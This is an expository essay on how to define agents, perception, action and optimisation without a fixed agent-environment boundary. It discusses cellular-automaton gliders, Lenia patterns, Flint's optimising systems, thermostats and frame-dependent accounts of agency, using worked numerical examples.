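In two different histories, a glider can occupy the same nine cells of an otherwise empty grid but head in opposite directions. The surroundings are identical but the gliders' next states differ, so each glider acts just by continuing to move. Biehl and Polani call this an action in extent if the two entities occupy different variables at the next step, and an action in value if they occupy the same variables with different values. A grasshopper acts in extent when it hops left instead of right. The memory in the standard perception-action loop can act only in value, because it always consists of the same variables.

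This definition sets a weaker condition for action than the argument from separate degrees of freedom, in which acting meant making a difference to something else. Here only the entity's own next state has to differ. For example, a frozen bit beside an unrelated coin acts at every step, because it could have been frozen at the other value.

The definition is also too strict in one respect. If a second frozen bit always matches the first, the surroundings determine the first bit's next value, so the first bit no longer acts, although nothing about it has changed. By the same reasoning, someone who always follows their plan stops acting once the plan is written down. Biehl and Polani would presumably accept this, because they want actions to be unpredictable to any observer within the world, but it is far from the ordinary meaning of "acting".

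They also accept that a purely random event can count as an action, and rely on the entity-set or a later account of goals to exclude it. The integration criterion excludes a coin tossed at every step. The coin's successive values don't make one another more probable, so it scores 0 and isn't an entity.

### What a pattern perceives

Biehl and Polani define perception as the influence of the surroundings on an entity. Since the entity's path already includes the results of that influence, they keep its past fixed and compare its possible futures:

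1. Take all entities that share its past up to time $t$ and still exist at $t+1$.
2. Take all states of the surroundings at $t$ that can occur with at least one of these entities.
3. Sort the entities into branches according to their state at $t+1$.
4. For each state of the surroundings, calculate the probability of each branch.
5. Group together the states of the surroundings that give every branch the same probability. Each group is one perception.

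For example, suppose one extra cell is on at time 0 in the grids above, two rows below and two columns to the right of the glider's bottom right cell. None of its neighbours are on, so it turns off at the next step and the glider continues as usual. The glider's perception is therefore the same as in an otherwise empty grid. If the extra cell is instead two rows below the middle of the glider's bottom row, the next step leaves six cells on, in an arrangement that isn't a glider. If only gliders count as entities, these surroundings aren't a perception, because no entity is left to be affected.

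To recover the perception-action loop, we let the entities be all possible histories of the agent's memory $m$. The branches are then the possible next states of the memory, and two environment states $e$ and $e'$ are the same perception when

$$p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t, e) = p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t, e') \quad\text{for every } m_{t+1}$$

This is almost the usual definition of a sensor reading, except that the usual one requires the equation to hold for every present state of the memory, and this one requires it only for the actual state. If an animal's memory doesn't respond to light while it sleeps, day and night are the same perception for the sleeping animal, even though the usual definition counts them as different readings.

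Actions correspond less closely to the loop's effector, which groups memory states by their influence on the environment. An action in the new sense is possible exactly when $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t) > 0$, meaning that the environment doesn't fully determine the memory's next state. Bertschinger and colleagues called this condition non-heteronomy. Of the three one-bit systems discussed earlier, the frozen bit and the flipper can act, but the copier can't.

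Biehl and Polani note that for any two interacting processes, we can group the states of each by their effects on the other, and add these groups to the model as sensor and effector without changing how either process behaves. For a Watt governor, two engine speeds count as different sensor readings if they move the arms differently. So anyone who has split a system into agent and environment can derive sensors and effectors from that split. In this sense, sensors and effectors are ways of describing an interaction, and the agent needn't contain a separate part for each.

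### Choosing the entity-set

Biehl and Polani call the entity-set a "largely independent choice". It could include every pattern, only those with organisational closure, or only the integrated ones. To give each entity a unique set of perceptions, the entity-set must meet a condition they call non-interpenetration, which means that two different entities can't be identical up to some time and then both continue in the same history.

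Biehl's own criterion doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a bit is 1 at ten successive times and never changes. Any two or more of these values form a pattern with a score of 1 bit, so these ten values contain 1,013 entities. The patterns covering times 1 to 3 and times 1 to 4 both occur, and they are identical through time 3. Using only some of the entities can avoid the overlap, but Biehl and Polani concede that the selection is arbitrary and that different selections can give different perceptions. Keeping only entities that no larger entity contains would leave one here, but it would also exclude any animal that belonged to a larger integrated pattern, such as a herd.

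The observer therefore has to make a choice again, this time of one criterion for the whole world. The law and the starting probabilities then determine which patterns satisfy it. This is better than drawing a boundary separately for each case, because the criterion can give answers the observer doesn't want, as it does for the unchanging bit.

### What a glider can distinguish

Randall Beer first treated the glider as a self-producing system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*. Its five on cells can make the right transitions only if their other neighbours are off, so he counts these off cells as part of the glider and as a kind of boundary. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he checked all 512 patterns of three by three cells and found 16 that qualify as gliders, made up of two basic shapes in four orientations, each with a mirror image.

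He then tested every combination of on and off in the 24 cells surrounding the glider, about 16.8 million for each shape. One shape died in 99.57% of them and the other in 99.87%. In the rest, the glider either continued as it would on an empty grid or changed into another of the 16 patterns, which could change its direction. The tens of thousands of surroundings that the glider survived fall into six classes according to the change they cause. Biehl and Polani regard their definition of perception as a formal version of this analysis, extended to random worlds.

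The glider also changes the cells around it, which in turn affect the glider. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) combines the glider's responses with those of its environment to work out every possible history of a glider in small enough grids.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) obtained the limits of survival without testing the surroundings one by one. They treated each update of a cell as a process that turns it on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. They then traced which processes make others possible, and found 352 processes joined by 5,912 links. Fitting these together gives the same 16 patterns and six classes as before.

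Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped that someone might derive viability from the dynamics instead of choosing a function for it, and this is a small example of that. The result doesn't look much like a list of vital signs, because the cells on which survival depends change from step to step and some lie outside the glider. But Beer and his co-authors began with a pattern that people had already identified as a glider.

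### Patterns that survive obstacles

A glider is too fragile to show much behaviour. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon and colleagues looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value from 0 to 1. Their version has 132 adjustable rule parameters and a starting pattern of 40 by 40 cells. They added a separate layer of obstacles that destroy any matter touching them.

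Each search began with 40 random rules and repeated the following steps 120 times:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached.
2. Start from the saved rule whose pattern had come closest to that position.
3. Adjust the rule and the starting pattern, usually after some random changes, so that after 50 steps the matter forms a disk at the target. Obstacles are placed at random in the right half of the grid.
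4. Test the result with 20 arrangements of obstacles and save it.

A pattern had to hold together as a single object, move, and survive at least 95% of runs in a final obstacle test to count as a sensorimotor agent. In the 2024 preprint, the test consisted of 50 runs of 2,000 steps, and each run had 23 randomly placed obstacles and one more in the pattern's path.

Nine of the ten searches found at least one such pattern. Of the 1,600 rules they produced, 486 gave moving patterns, and 261 of these passed the obstacle test. A random search using the same number of simulations tried 117,000 rules, which gave 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed. The method is clearly better at finding moving patterns, but it is less clear that those patterns are more likely to pass the test. Of its moving patterns, 54% passed, compared with 67% of those from the random search, though 30 is a small sample.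 The method's patterns moved faster among obstacles than those from the random search.

Hamon and colleagues then put the ten best patterns through 45 tests that the search hadn't included. The patterns nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles. They also survived most changes of size, and they survived when only a random selection of cells updated at each step. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise often destroyed them, and many smaller or more symmetrical starting shapes never developed into a working pattern. Some patterns could meet without merging, and some collisions produced a third pattern.

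### Reacting without a sensor

These patterns have no separate sensor or effector. An obstacle destroys part of the pattern, and the pattern changes direction as it grows back. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of one by hand, with no obstacle nearby, it turned and regrew in the same way. Its shape serves as both sensor and effector, as the arms do in a Watt governor. The pattern responds to an obstacle only through the damage to itself, much as a person who pulls a hand away from a hot stove responds to a change in their own body. Hamon and colleagues also compare the pattern's sensing to touch.

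The lack of separate parts is therefore a poor reason to deny that these patterns are agents, but their recovery isn't enough to show that they are. A soap bubble also deforms when something presses on it, springs back and drifts away. Unlike a bubble, the Lenia patterns replace matter they have lost. They also come closer to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because they rebuild themselves, can die, and can turn, which changes the obstacles they meet next.

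The turning matters only if it helps a pattern survive. For a glider, turning can hardly be separated from surviving, because the turned glider is the form in which it survives. For a Lenia pattern, one could test this by comparing it with another that regrows equally well but keeps its old heading. The published tests measure survival and speed but don't separate regrowing from turning. The patterns also don't need to find food, since Lenia doesn't conserve matter, and they move because the search selected rules that made them move. In the preprint, Hamon and colleagues called their test for a stable object an "agency filter". The published version calls it a "stable soliton filter", which is more accurate because the test detects solitons, patterns that keep their shape as they travel.

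## Optimisation defined for the whole system, with no agent marked off

We can ask whether a grid recovers from a collision without first saying which of its cells make up an agent. In the same way, Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* considers a physically closed system that contains both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on. Flint calls this an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad set of starting states, the basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. Its robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand and how large they can be.

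One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The contents of the chamber move from many possible starting arrangements towards one that includes a finished house. If someone takes down a wall, the builders rebuild it. The definition doesn't require us to call the builders the agent and the bricks the environment.

### A world with sixteen states

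Suppose a world has sixteen states, numbered 1 to 16. States 1 to 12, including state 6 itself, all lead to state 6. The other four form a loop, from 13 to 14 to 15 to 16 and back to 13. The target set contains only state 6, and its basin contains states 1 to 12.

We now add a disturbance. After each move there is a 10% chance of a push, which is equally likely to shift the state up or down by one. A push past either end does nothing. A push from state 6 leads to 5 or 7, and both lead straight back to 6, so in the long run the world is in state 6 90% of the time. This is true even if the world starts in the loop, because a push from 13 to 12 moves it out and no push can move it back.

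If we now swap the names of states 6 and 12, states 1 to 12 all lead to state 12. The basin still has twelve states and the target set still has one, but an upward push from the target now lands in the loop. This happens on 5% of steps, so each visit to the basin lasts 20 steps on average. In the long run the world spends only 20% of its time in the basin and 19% in the target state. Making pushes rarer lengthens the visits but also delays the returns, so the share of time spent in the basin stays at 20%.

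Without the pushes, the two rules differ only in the names of two states. The rule determines the basin, but robustness also depends on which states a push can move the system between. If we count the pushes as part of the rule, the basin includes all sixteen states of the first world, since they all lead to the target. Flint's definition therefore requires us to separate the dynamics from whatever disturbs them, though not the agent from its environment.

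### Flint's examples

Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it. Flint takes the basin to include every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. An estimate of −1 leads to $-\sqrt2$, an estimate of 0 stays at 0, and an estimate of 100 leads to larger and larger numbers. But the program reaches $\sqrt2$ from any estimate above 0 and below 15.

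A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, since the ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, since cutting one wire may disable it.

Flint uses "duality" for how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. The robot and ball have high duality. They are also retargetable, because changing a few bits in the robot's memory can send the ball somewhere else. A tree is an optimising system with low duality. It grows from a seed towards full size, and may regrow if someone cuts it down at the trunk. No single part of the tree grows the rest, and even its DNA does nothing without the cells around it.

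Some systems that Flint rules out are harder to exclude than he suggests. He finds no target in a billiard table because moving one ball while several are rolling changes where the balls come to rest. But if we define the table's state by the balls' speeds as well as their positions, the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of all possible states, and friction returns the table to one of them after any ordinary push. The table is then an optimising system with those states as its target.

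A satellite is a similar case. Flint excludes it because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But thin air slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so wreckage on the ground is a target with a large basin if we treat air resistance as part of the system rather than as a disturbance.

His argument about a capped bottle of water is stronger. The cap keeps the water in but doesn't bring spilled water back, so the basin and the target set are the same, and neither can be smaller than the other however we measure them.

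Flint considers the universe as a whole an extremely weak optimising system at best. It moves towards maximum entropy, but almost all its possible states are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. This conclusion depends on counting microscopic arrangements. A metal bar that is hot at one end also moves towards higher entropy, but if we count temperature distributions instead, its target is a single uniform distribution out of infinitely many possible ones.

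### Small by what measure?

The basic laws of classical physics never merge two states into one. If a basin contains $N$ microscopic states, they lead to $N$ different states at any later time, so a target set that includes all of those later states must have at least $N$ members. (For continuous states, the same argument applies to volumes.) The sixteen-state rule breaks this condition by turning twelve states into one. When a ball settles in a valley, the range of its possible positions shrinks, but its energy spreads among the molecules of the ball and the ground. In a closed system, then, the target can be smaller than the basin only when we measure both by just some of the variables, such as the ball's position.

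Because every sealed chamber eventually runs out of usable energy, Flint considers letting a power source outside the system supply more, or requiring the tendency to hold only up to a certain time. An open system can also release entropy as heat, which allows its own target set to be small. But someone then has to specify where the system ends.

Even after we choose the variables, adding irrelevant ones can make a system look like a stronger optimiser. Suppose the sixteen-state world also has a ten-bit memory that the rule resets to zero at every step. The basin grows from 12 states to 12,288 while the target set still has one, but the world is no better at reaching state 6. We could insist on the simplest adequate description, but people may disagree about which description is simplest or what it has to describe.

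Another option is to replace the target set with a scale that ranks states as better or worse. The definition would then cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, who has no final state to reach. However, after watching almost any system, we could invent a scale that fits what it did. To prevent this, the scale would have to be simple or chosen in advance, which again requires a standard of simplicity or someone to choose.

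### Robustness in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's ideas to a world where we can check every step. A candidate agent is a finite pattern $p$, and its context $c$ is a state of the grid. A mask specifies which cells of the context to replace with cells from $p$, giving a new state $c(p)$. The pattern is robust for a target set $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, a grid starting at $c(p)$ eventually reaches a state in $P$. For a given pattern and target set, the basin is the largest such $C$.

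An eater is a pattern that can destroy certain gliders that hit it and then return to its own shape. If the target is a grid containing only the eater, the basin includes contexts with a suitable incoming glider. The essay compares an eater to a ball in a valley. It compares a glider, which doesn't return to its old course after a collision, to a satellite.

A block, a square of four cells that stays as it is, is the counterpart of the bottle cap. Yet a block can repair itself slightly. If we turn off one of its cells, the cell comes back at the next step, but if we turn on a cell directly beside the block, the whole pattern vanishes within four steps. The definition leaves out the first case because it counts only disturbances from the context, not damage to the pattern itself.

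The essay doesn't settle how to measure the size of a target set or of a change. For example, rotating a glider gun, a pattern that fires gliders, aims its gliders at a different quarter of the grid. The change is small if we measure the instruction "rotate", but large if we count altered cells. The essay also suggests that retargetability may conflict with robustness. A new input can give a computer built from cells a new goal, so a context that alters its input can also stop it from reaching the old goal.

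This approach doesn't remove the split entirely, because to ask what a pattern would do in another context, we have to specify which cells count as the pattern. But the mask is needed only to set up the starting state. After that, the rule applies to the whole grid, and nothing tracks which cells came from the agent.

### Death and one-step solutions

An early version of the essay counted the empty grid as an optimising system, because a few scattered live cells added to it die out and leave it empty again. The current version drops this example. Any finite pattern is just as robust against scattered cells that die out in the empty space around it, so by the same reasoning every finite pattern would qualify.

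Death is harder to dismiss. For an organism it is a large target, since there are far more ways to be dead than alive. But if death in the Game of Life means an empty grid, it is a single state that many others lead to. A black hole that swallows nearby stars also has a broad basin of attraction and a small target, at least as measured by the stars' positions.

*Defining optimization* accepts that systems with attractors are optimisers and treats agents as a more interesting class. This seems reasonable, but it means we can't conclude that a system is an agent just because it optimises.

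Flint's definition also fits poorly with optimisers that don't work by successive steps. To find the minimum of $(x-3)^2$, a program can set its derivative, $2(x-3)$, to zero and get 3 at once. It has no running estimate to correct, and an error in the middle of the calculation may give the wrong answer. The computer does pass through a series of physical states to reach the answer, which gives the system a target but doesn't make the calculation robust. Although both solve the problem, this program ranks below a slower one that corrects itself, because Flint's definition describes recovery from error better than it describes getting something right the first time.

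### The thermostat and the room

Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20°C and off at 23°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The system cycles through six states: on at 20, 21 and 22°C, then off at 23, 22 and 21°C.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines regulation for the combined system. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. The six states above meet this condition.

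The condition doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the room. The thermostat keeps the room within its range by switching the heater, but we can also say that the room keeps the thermostat switching by warming and cooling. Virgo and colleagues accept this symmetry, and hold that calling one part the regulator expresses an observer's stance. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. For example, the observer could read "on" as the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, but could equally take a room temperature of 20 degrees to register that the heater is on. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a similar symmetry, in which every frame has a dual that swaps agent and environment.

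Retargetability might help decide whether the thermostat controls the room or the room controls the thermostat. A small turn of the thermostat's dial changes the range of temperatures the room moves within, whereas opening a window usually doesn't, as long as the heater can keep up. This is decent evidence that the thermostat is in control. But putting a candle beside the thermostat also changes the temperature of the rest of the room, and the candle is part of the room, so a small change on either side can alter the target.

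### When the environment computes the agent

Flint starts from the whole system. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start from the framework behind AIXI and remove the separation in stages. In the usual framework, the value of an agent's future depends on two sets of probabilities:

$$V(h_{t-1}) = \sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t \mid h_{t-1},a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_t)+V(h_t)\big]$$

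Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The agent $\pi$ determines the probabilities of actions $a_t$, and the environment $\rho$ determines those of observations $o_t$. Orseau and Ring replace these channels as follows:

| Version | In place of the action | In place of the observation | What runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
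| Usual framework | the action itself | the observation itself | a separate machine |
| Embedded in space | a new program the agent proposes for itself | the program the environment actually gives it | a separate machine |
| Embedded in space and time | no separate channel | no separate channel | the environment |

In the middle version, the environment can write anything it would have sent as an observation directly into the agent's program. In the last version, it also runs the program, so only the sequence of programs remains:

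$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The single factor $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})$ replaces both the action and the observation probabilities. It is the probability that the environment produces the program $\pi_t$ next, given the programs it has produced so far. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

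Orseau and Ring describe a cellular automaton in which the agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, and one starting program's heart survives each step with probability 0.9 and another's with probability 0.5. If we count from the second step, the programs' values are 0.41 and 0.17. We can rank the programs without identifying anything either one senses or does.

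We still have to specify the starting program and the utility function. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary may blur or disappear once the agent and environment interact, and that $\pi_t$ can later be a window onto any part of the environment, or all of it. They add that only the processes that write the starting program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice, and that these processes are themselves part of the environment. They leave open which part of the computation is the agent.

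### From optimisation to agency

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley shows that a system can reliably reach a small target without containing an agent. To exclude such cases, one might require the system to succeed in many different environments, with no advance information about which one it is in. A ball can reach the bottom from many starting points but can't get past a barrier, whereas a person can look for a way around. Success across environments is a better sign of agency, but it still doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent.

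Flint thinks we shouldn't always expect to be able to say which part of a system is the optimiser. A person needs a liver to stay alive and earn money, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver is trying to earn money. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This is convincing for a tree, whose growth depends on all its parts together, but less so for a robot moving a ball, where we can reprogram the robot and watch the target change. The question may have no general answer, but it can still have an answer in particular cases.

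Flint's definition doesn't mark off an agent, which is a gap for a theory of agency. Imagine two chess players in a sealed room, where White almost always wins. If someone knocks over the pieces, the players put them back and continue. The whole system reliably moves towards a win for White, so the definition gives it that target. Black is trying just as hard to win, but Black's goal doesn't appear in this description. We could discover that goal by watching Black play a weaker opponent, but then we have to separate Black from the rest of the room.

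## Whether the split is a fact or a choice

To describe Black's goal, we have to draw a line around Black. Abel and colleagues call any such line arbitrary. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a separate commitment. These four commitments make up a reference frame, and Abel and colleagues hold that the other three are as arbitrary as the boundary.

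"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" calls its argument purely philosophical. It doesn't define a frame mathematically or prove its claim formally, though it expresses the hope that someone will do both. Its case therefore rests on the examples and earlier results it gives for each condition of agency, and this evidence varies in strength.

### A boundary that changes the best strategy

The evidence about boundaries comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. A program that learns to play a video game usually shrinks the screen image before using it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count this step as part of either the program or the game.

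The best strategy can depend on which split we choose, as a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples shows. A player picks one of two doors, each hiding a coin. The coin behind the first door shows heads 90% of the time, and the coin behind the second shows heads 50% of the time. The player then calls heads or tails and wins if the call is right. A camera photographs the coin before the call, but a filter removes the coin from the picture.

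- If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent never sees the coin. Its best strategy is to pick the first door and call heads, which wins 90% of the time.
- If the filter belongs to the agent, the agent's input includes the coin. Its best strategy is to call whatever the coin shows, which always wins, so either door will do.

The machinery is the same wherever we draw the boundary, so if the player picks the second door and calls heads, it wins half the time either way. Jiang notes that the expected reward of a fixed strategy never depends on the boundary. The best strategy does depend on it, because putting the filter inside the agent adds strategies that use the whole picture. This is good evidence that some important quantities are relative to a boundary. But "best" compares an agent with others it might have been, so we should expect the best strategy to change when the alternatives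 do.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the more general objection that a boundary determines which system we are asking about, so a new boundary may give us a different agent instead of a different answer about the same one. They reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame, so their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

### The source of an action

A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeat comes from the bird. To settle such cases, Abel and colleagues turn to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

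Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that tries to go right finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and one that tries to go left finds it with probability 0.30. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. They can also find out what the mouse is after. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to the cheese.

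This method needs a list of variables to experiment on, and Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues as acknowledging that this makes its results "relative to a frame". For example, in a learning system called an actor-critic, the number of agents depends on the list. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If the list includes variables for both parts, there are two agents, one aiming for accurate estimates and the other for highly rated actions. If we leave out the critic's variables, there is one agent, which aims for reward.

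However, Kenton and colleagues also discuss an incorrect diagram of the same system. It treats the critic, but not the actor, as an agent, which implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. The two accurate descriptions are compatible, since the simpler one just leaves out detail. So the number of agents depends on which variables we choose, but once we have chosen them, experiments can show that an answer is wrong.

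The method also separates variables that describe what happens from variables that describe the rules governing it, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats this separation as arbitrary and does without it. It measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour instead of classifying the system as an agent or not.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on how far back in time we look. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. A post about the paper, also called *discovering agents*, suggests treating them as a single physical object extended over time, much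 like Biehl's patterns.

### Goals and adaptation

Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could be said to have the goal of staying at 20°C, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. A result about inferring rewards from behaviour shows the problem formally. If the reward is always zero, every strategy does equally well, so any behaviour fits the goal. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help us predict the system.

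This is the most convincing of the four arguments. Experiments can distinguish a working thermostat from a broken one, since only the working one responds when we turn the dial. But they never rule out the zero reward, which fits the behavior of both. We have to reject it on other grounds, for example because it doesn't help us predict what the thermostat will do next.

The argument about adaptation is weaker. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule. According to Abel and colleagues, it is adaptive in a frame where any change of output counts, but not in one where only a change of rule counts. It would be simpler to say that the thermostat responds but doesn't learn, which is true without any choice of frame. We still have to decide whether agency requires responding or learning, but that is a question about what the word means.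 Abel and colleagues expect frame-dependence to remain however people define agency, but in this case settling the definition seems to remove it.

### Relative and arbitrary

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative and that the commitments it depends on are arbitrary. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A train's speed is relative to the track, for example, but it is still a fact.

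Suppose two trains travel in the same direction at 30 and 20 metres per second relative to the track. Relative to a car moving the same way at speed $u$, a train with velocity $v$ has velocity

$$v' = v - u$$

From a car moving at 20 metres per second, the trains' velocities are 10 and 0. The formula converts velocities measured from one car into velocities measured from another. Some facts are the same in every frame. The first train gains on the second by 10 metres per second whichever car we choose, so whether they collide doesn't depend on that choice.

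Some frames are also better than others. When a car brakes hard, a loose bag slides forward although nothing pushes it, so Newton's laws don't hold in their usual form in the car's frame. This gives physicists a reason to prefer frames that don't accelerate.

Agency resembles velocity in some of these respects. Given a boundary, a list of variables and a standard for goals and adaptation, it is a fact whether a system meets the conditions. Some quantities, such as the expected reward of a fixed strategy, don't depend on the boundary. But Abel and colleagues don't offer a rule like $v - u$ for converting a verdict from one frame to another. Without one, it is harder to tell whether two people who disagree about a thermostat are describing the same facts in different ways.

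To show that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, one would have to show not only that many boundaries are possible, but also that none has better support than the others. For example, a world might consist of four bits, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in which $a$ and $b$ swap values at every step, and so do $c$ and $d$. We can divide the bits into two groups in seven ways, but only the division into $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ has no influence crossing it. The two pairs aren't an agent and its environment, since they never interact. But if $a$ occasionally changed $d$, this would still be the division with the least influence crossing it.

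### Can a rule choose the frame?

The four-bit example suggests a reply to Abel and colleagues. We could choose the frame by a rule, taking the split and timescale that maximise some measure, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose for semantic information. One objection is that someone must still choose what to maximise, and that choice affects the result. Minimising influence across the boundary works well for four bits, but it would rank a stone in deep space above any animal. The two autonomy measures give opposite scores to a bit that copies its environment, and semantic information doesn't distinguish food from memory.

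The rejoinder is correct, but it applies to nearly every scientific classification. Astronomers chose a definition of a planet that requires a body to have cleared its orbit of other objects, but they couldn't then choose whether Pluto met it. Similarly, someone who applies a single criterion, such as Biehl's, to a whole world can't also choose where the split falls.

That first choice would look less arbitrary if several reasonable measures gave the same boundary. For the small examples in earlier sections, they often don't. This may be partly because systems of one or two bits are too simple to have most of the features that distinguish animals from stones. If measures of persistence, integration and semantic information all gave the same boundary for a bacterium, it would be hard to call that boundary arbitrary, even though people had chosen each measure.

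Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for selecting frames are defensible. They mention one candidate from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is roughly that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we use what we know about how it is meant to work. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is better for a chess player, and the physical stance is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

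Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Let $x$ be the inputs a system has received and $y$ its outputs. $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over a set of possible agents, and $M_d(y \mid x)$ is the same average over a set of possible devices. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

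$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the triangle was aiming for one of the balloons. Under the device description, it chose each move based on what was in front of it and its last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it went in circles or turned at every wall, the device description fit far better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

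In one test the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When the observer assumed that agents could change goals, the agent description made these moves nearly $10^{15}$ times as probable as the device description did. When the observer assumed that they couldn't, the device description made the moves more probable, by a factor of about $10^{12}$. The moves were the same in both cases, which is clear evidence that the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions. But the observer had a reason to prefer the first assumption, because agents that could change goals predicted the moves far better than devices or agents with fixed goals did.

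A thermostat is close to the dividing line. Orseau and colleagues note that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. The behaviour of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Their own test excludes the rock for this reason, though it requires experiments, while Orseau and colleagues need only a record of the system's behaviour.

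### A thermostat with beliefs

An interpretation can be judged by standards other than prediction. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how a system works inside, and look for beliefs and goals consistent with those workings.

Their definition begins with a machine that has internal states $m$, inputs $i$ and outputs. At each step it receives an input and moves to a next state $m'$ with probability $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$. Its output, $\omega(m)$, depends only on its state.

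An observer then supplies an imaginary problem for the machine to solve. The problem has hidden states $h$, which the machine doesn't observe directly. If the machine takes action $a$ in hidden state $h$, it earns a reward $r(h,a)$, and with probability $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$ the next hidden state is $h'$ and the machine receives input $i$. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The observer also assigns each internal state $m$ a belief $\psi(h \mid m)$, which gives a probability for each hidden state.

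The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

1. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule. For every input that is possible according to the belief, and every next state $m'$ that the machine can then enter,

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\,\psi(h \mid m)}$$

2. The outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. That is, $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the strategy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

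Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the machine and the problem together. The rewards and hidden states don't need to exist physically, since they are part of the interpretation.

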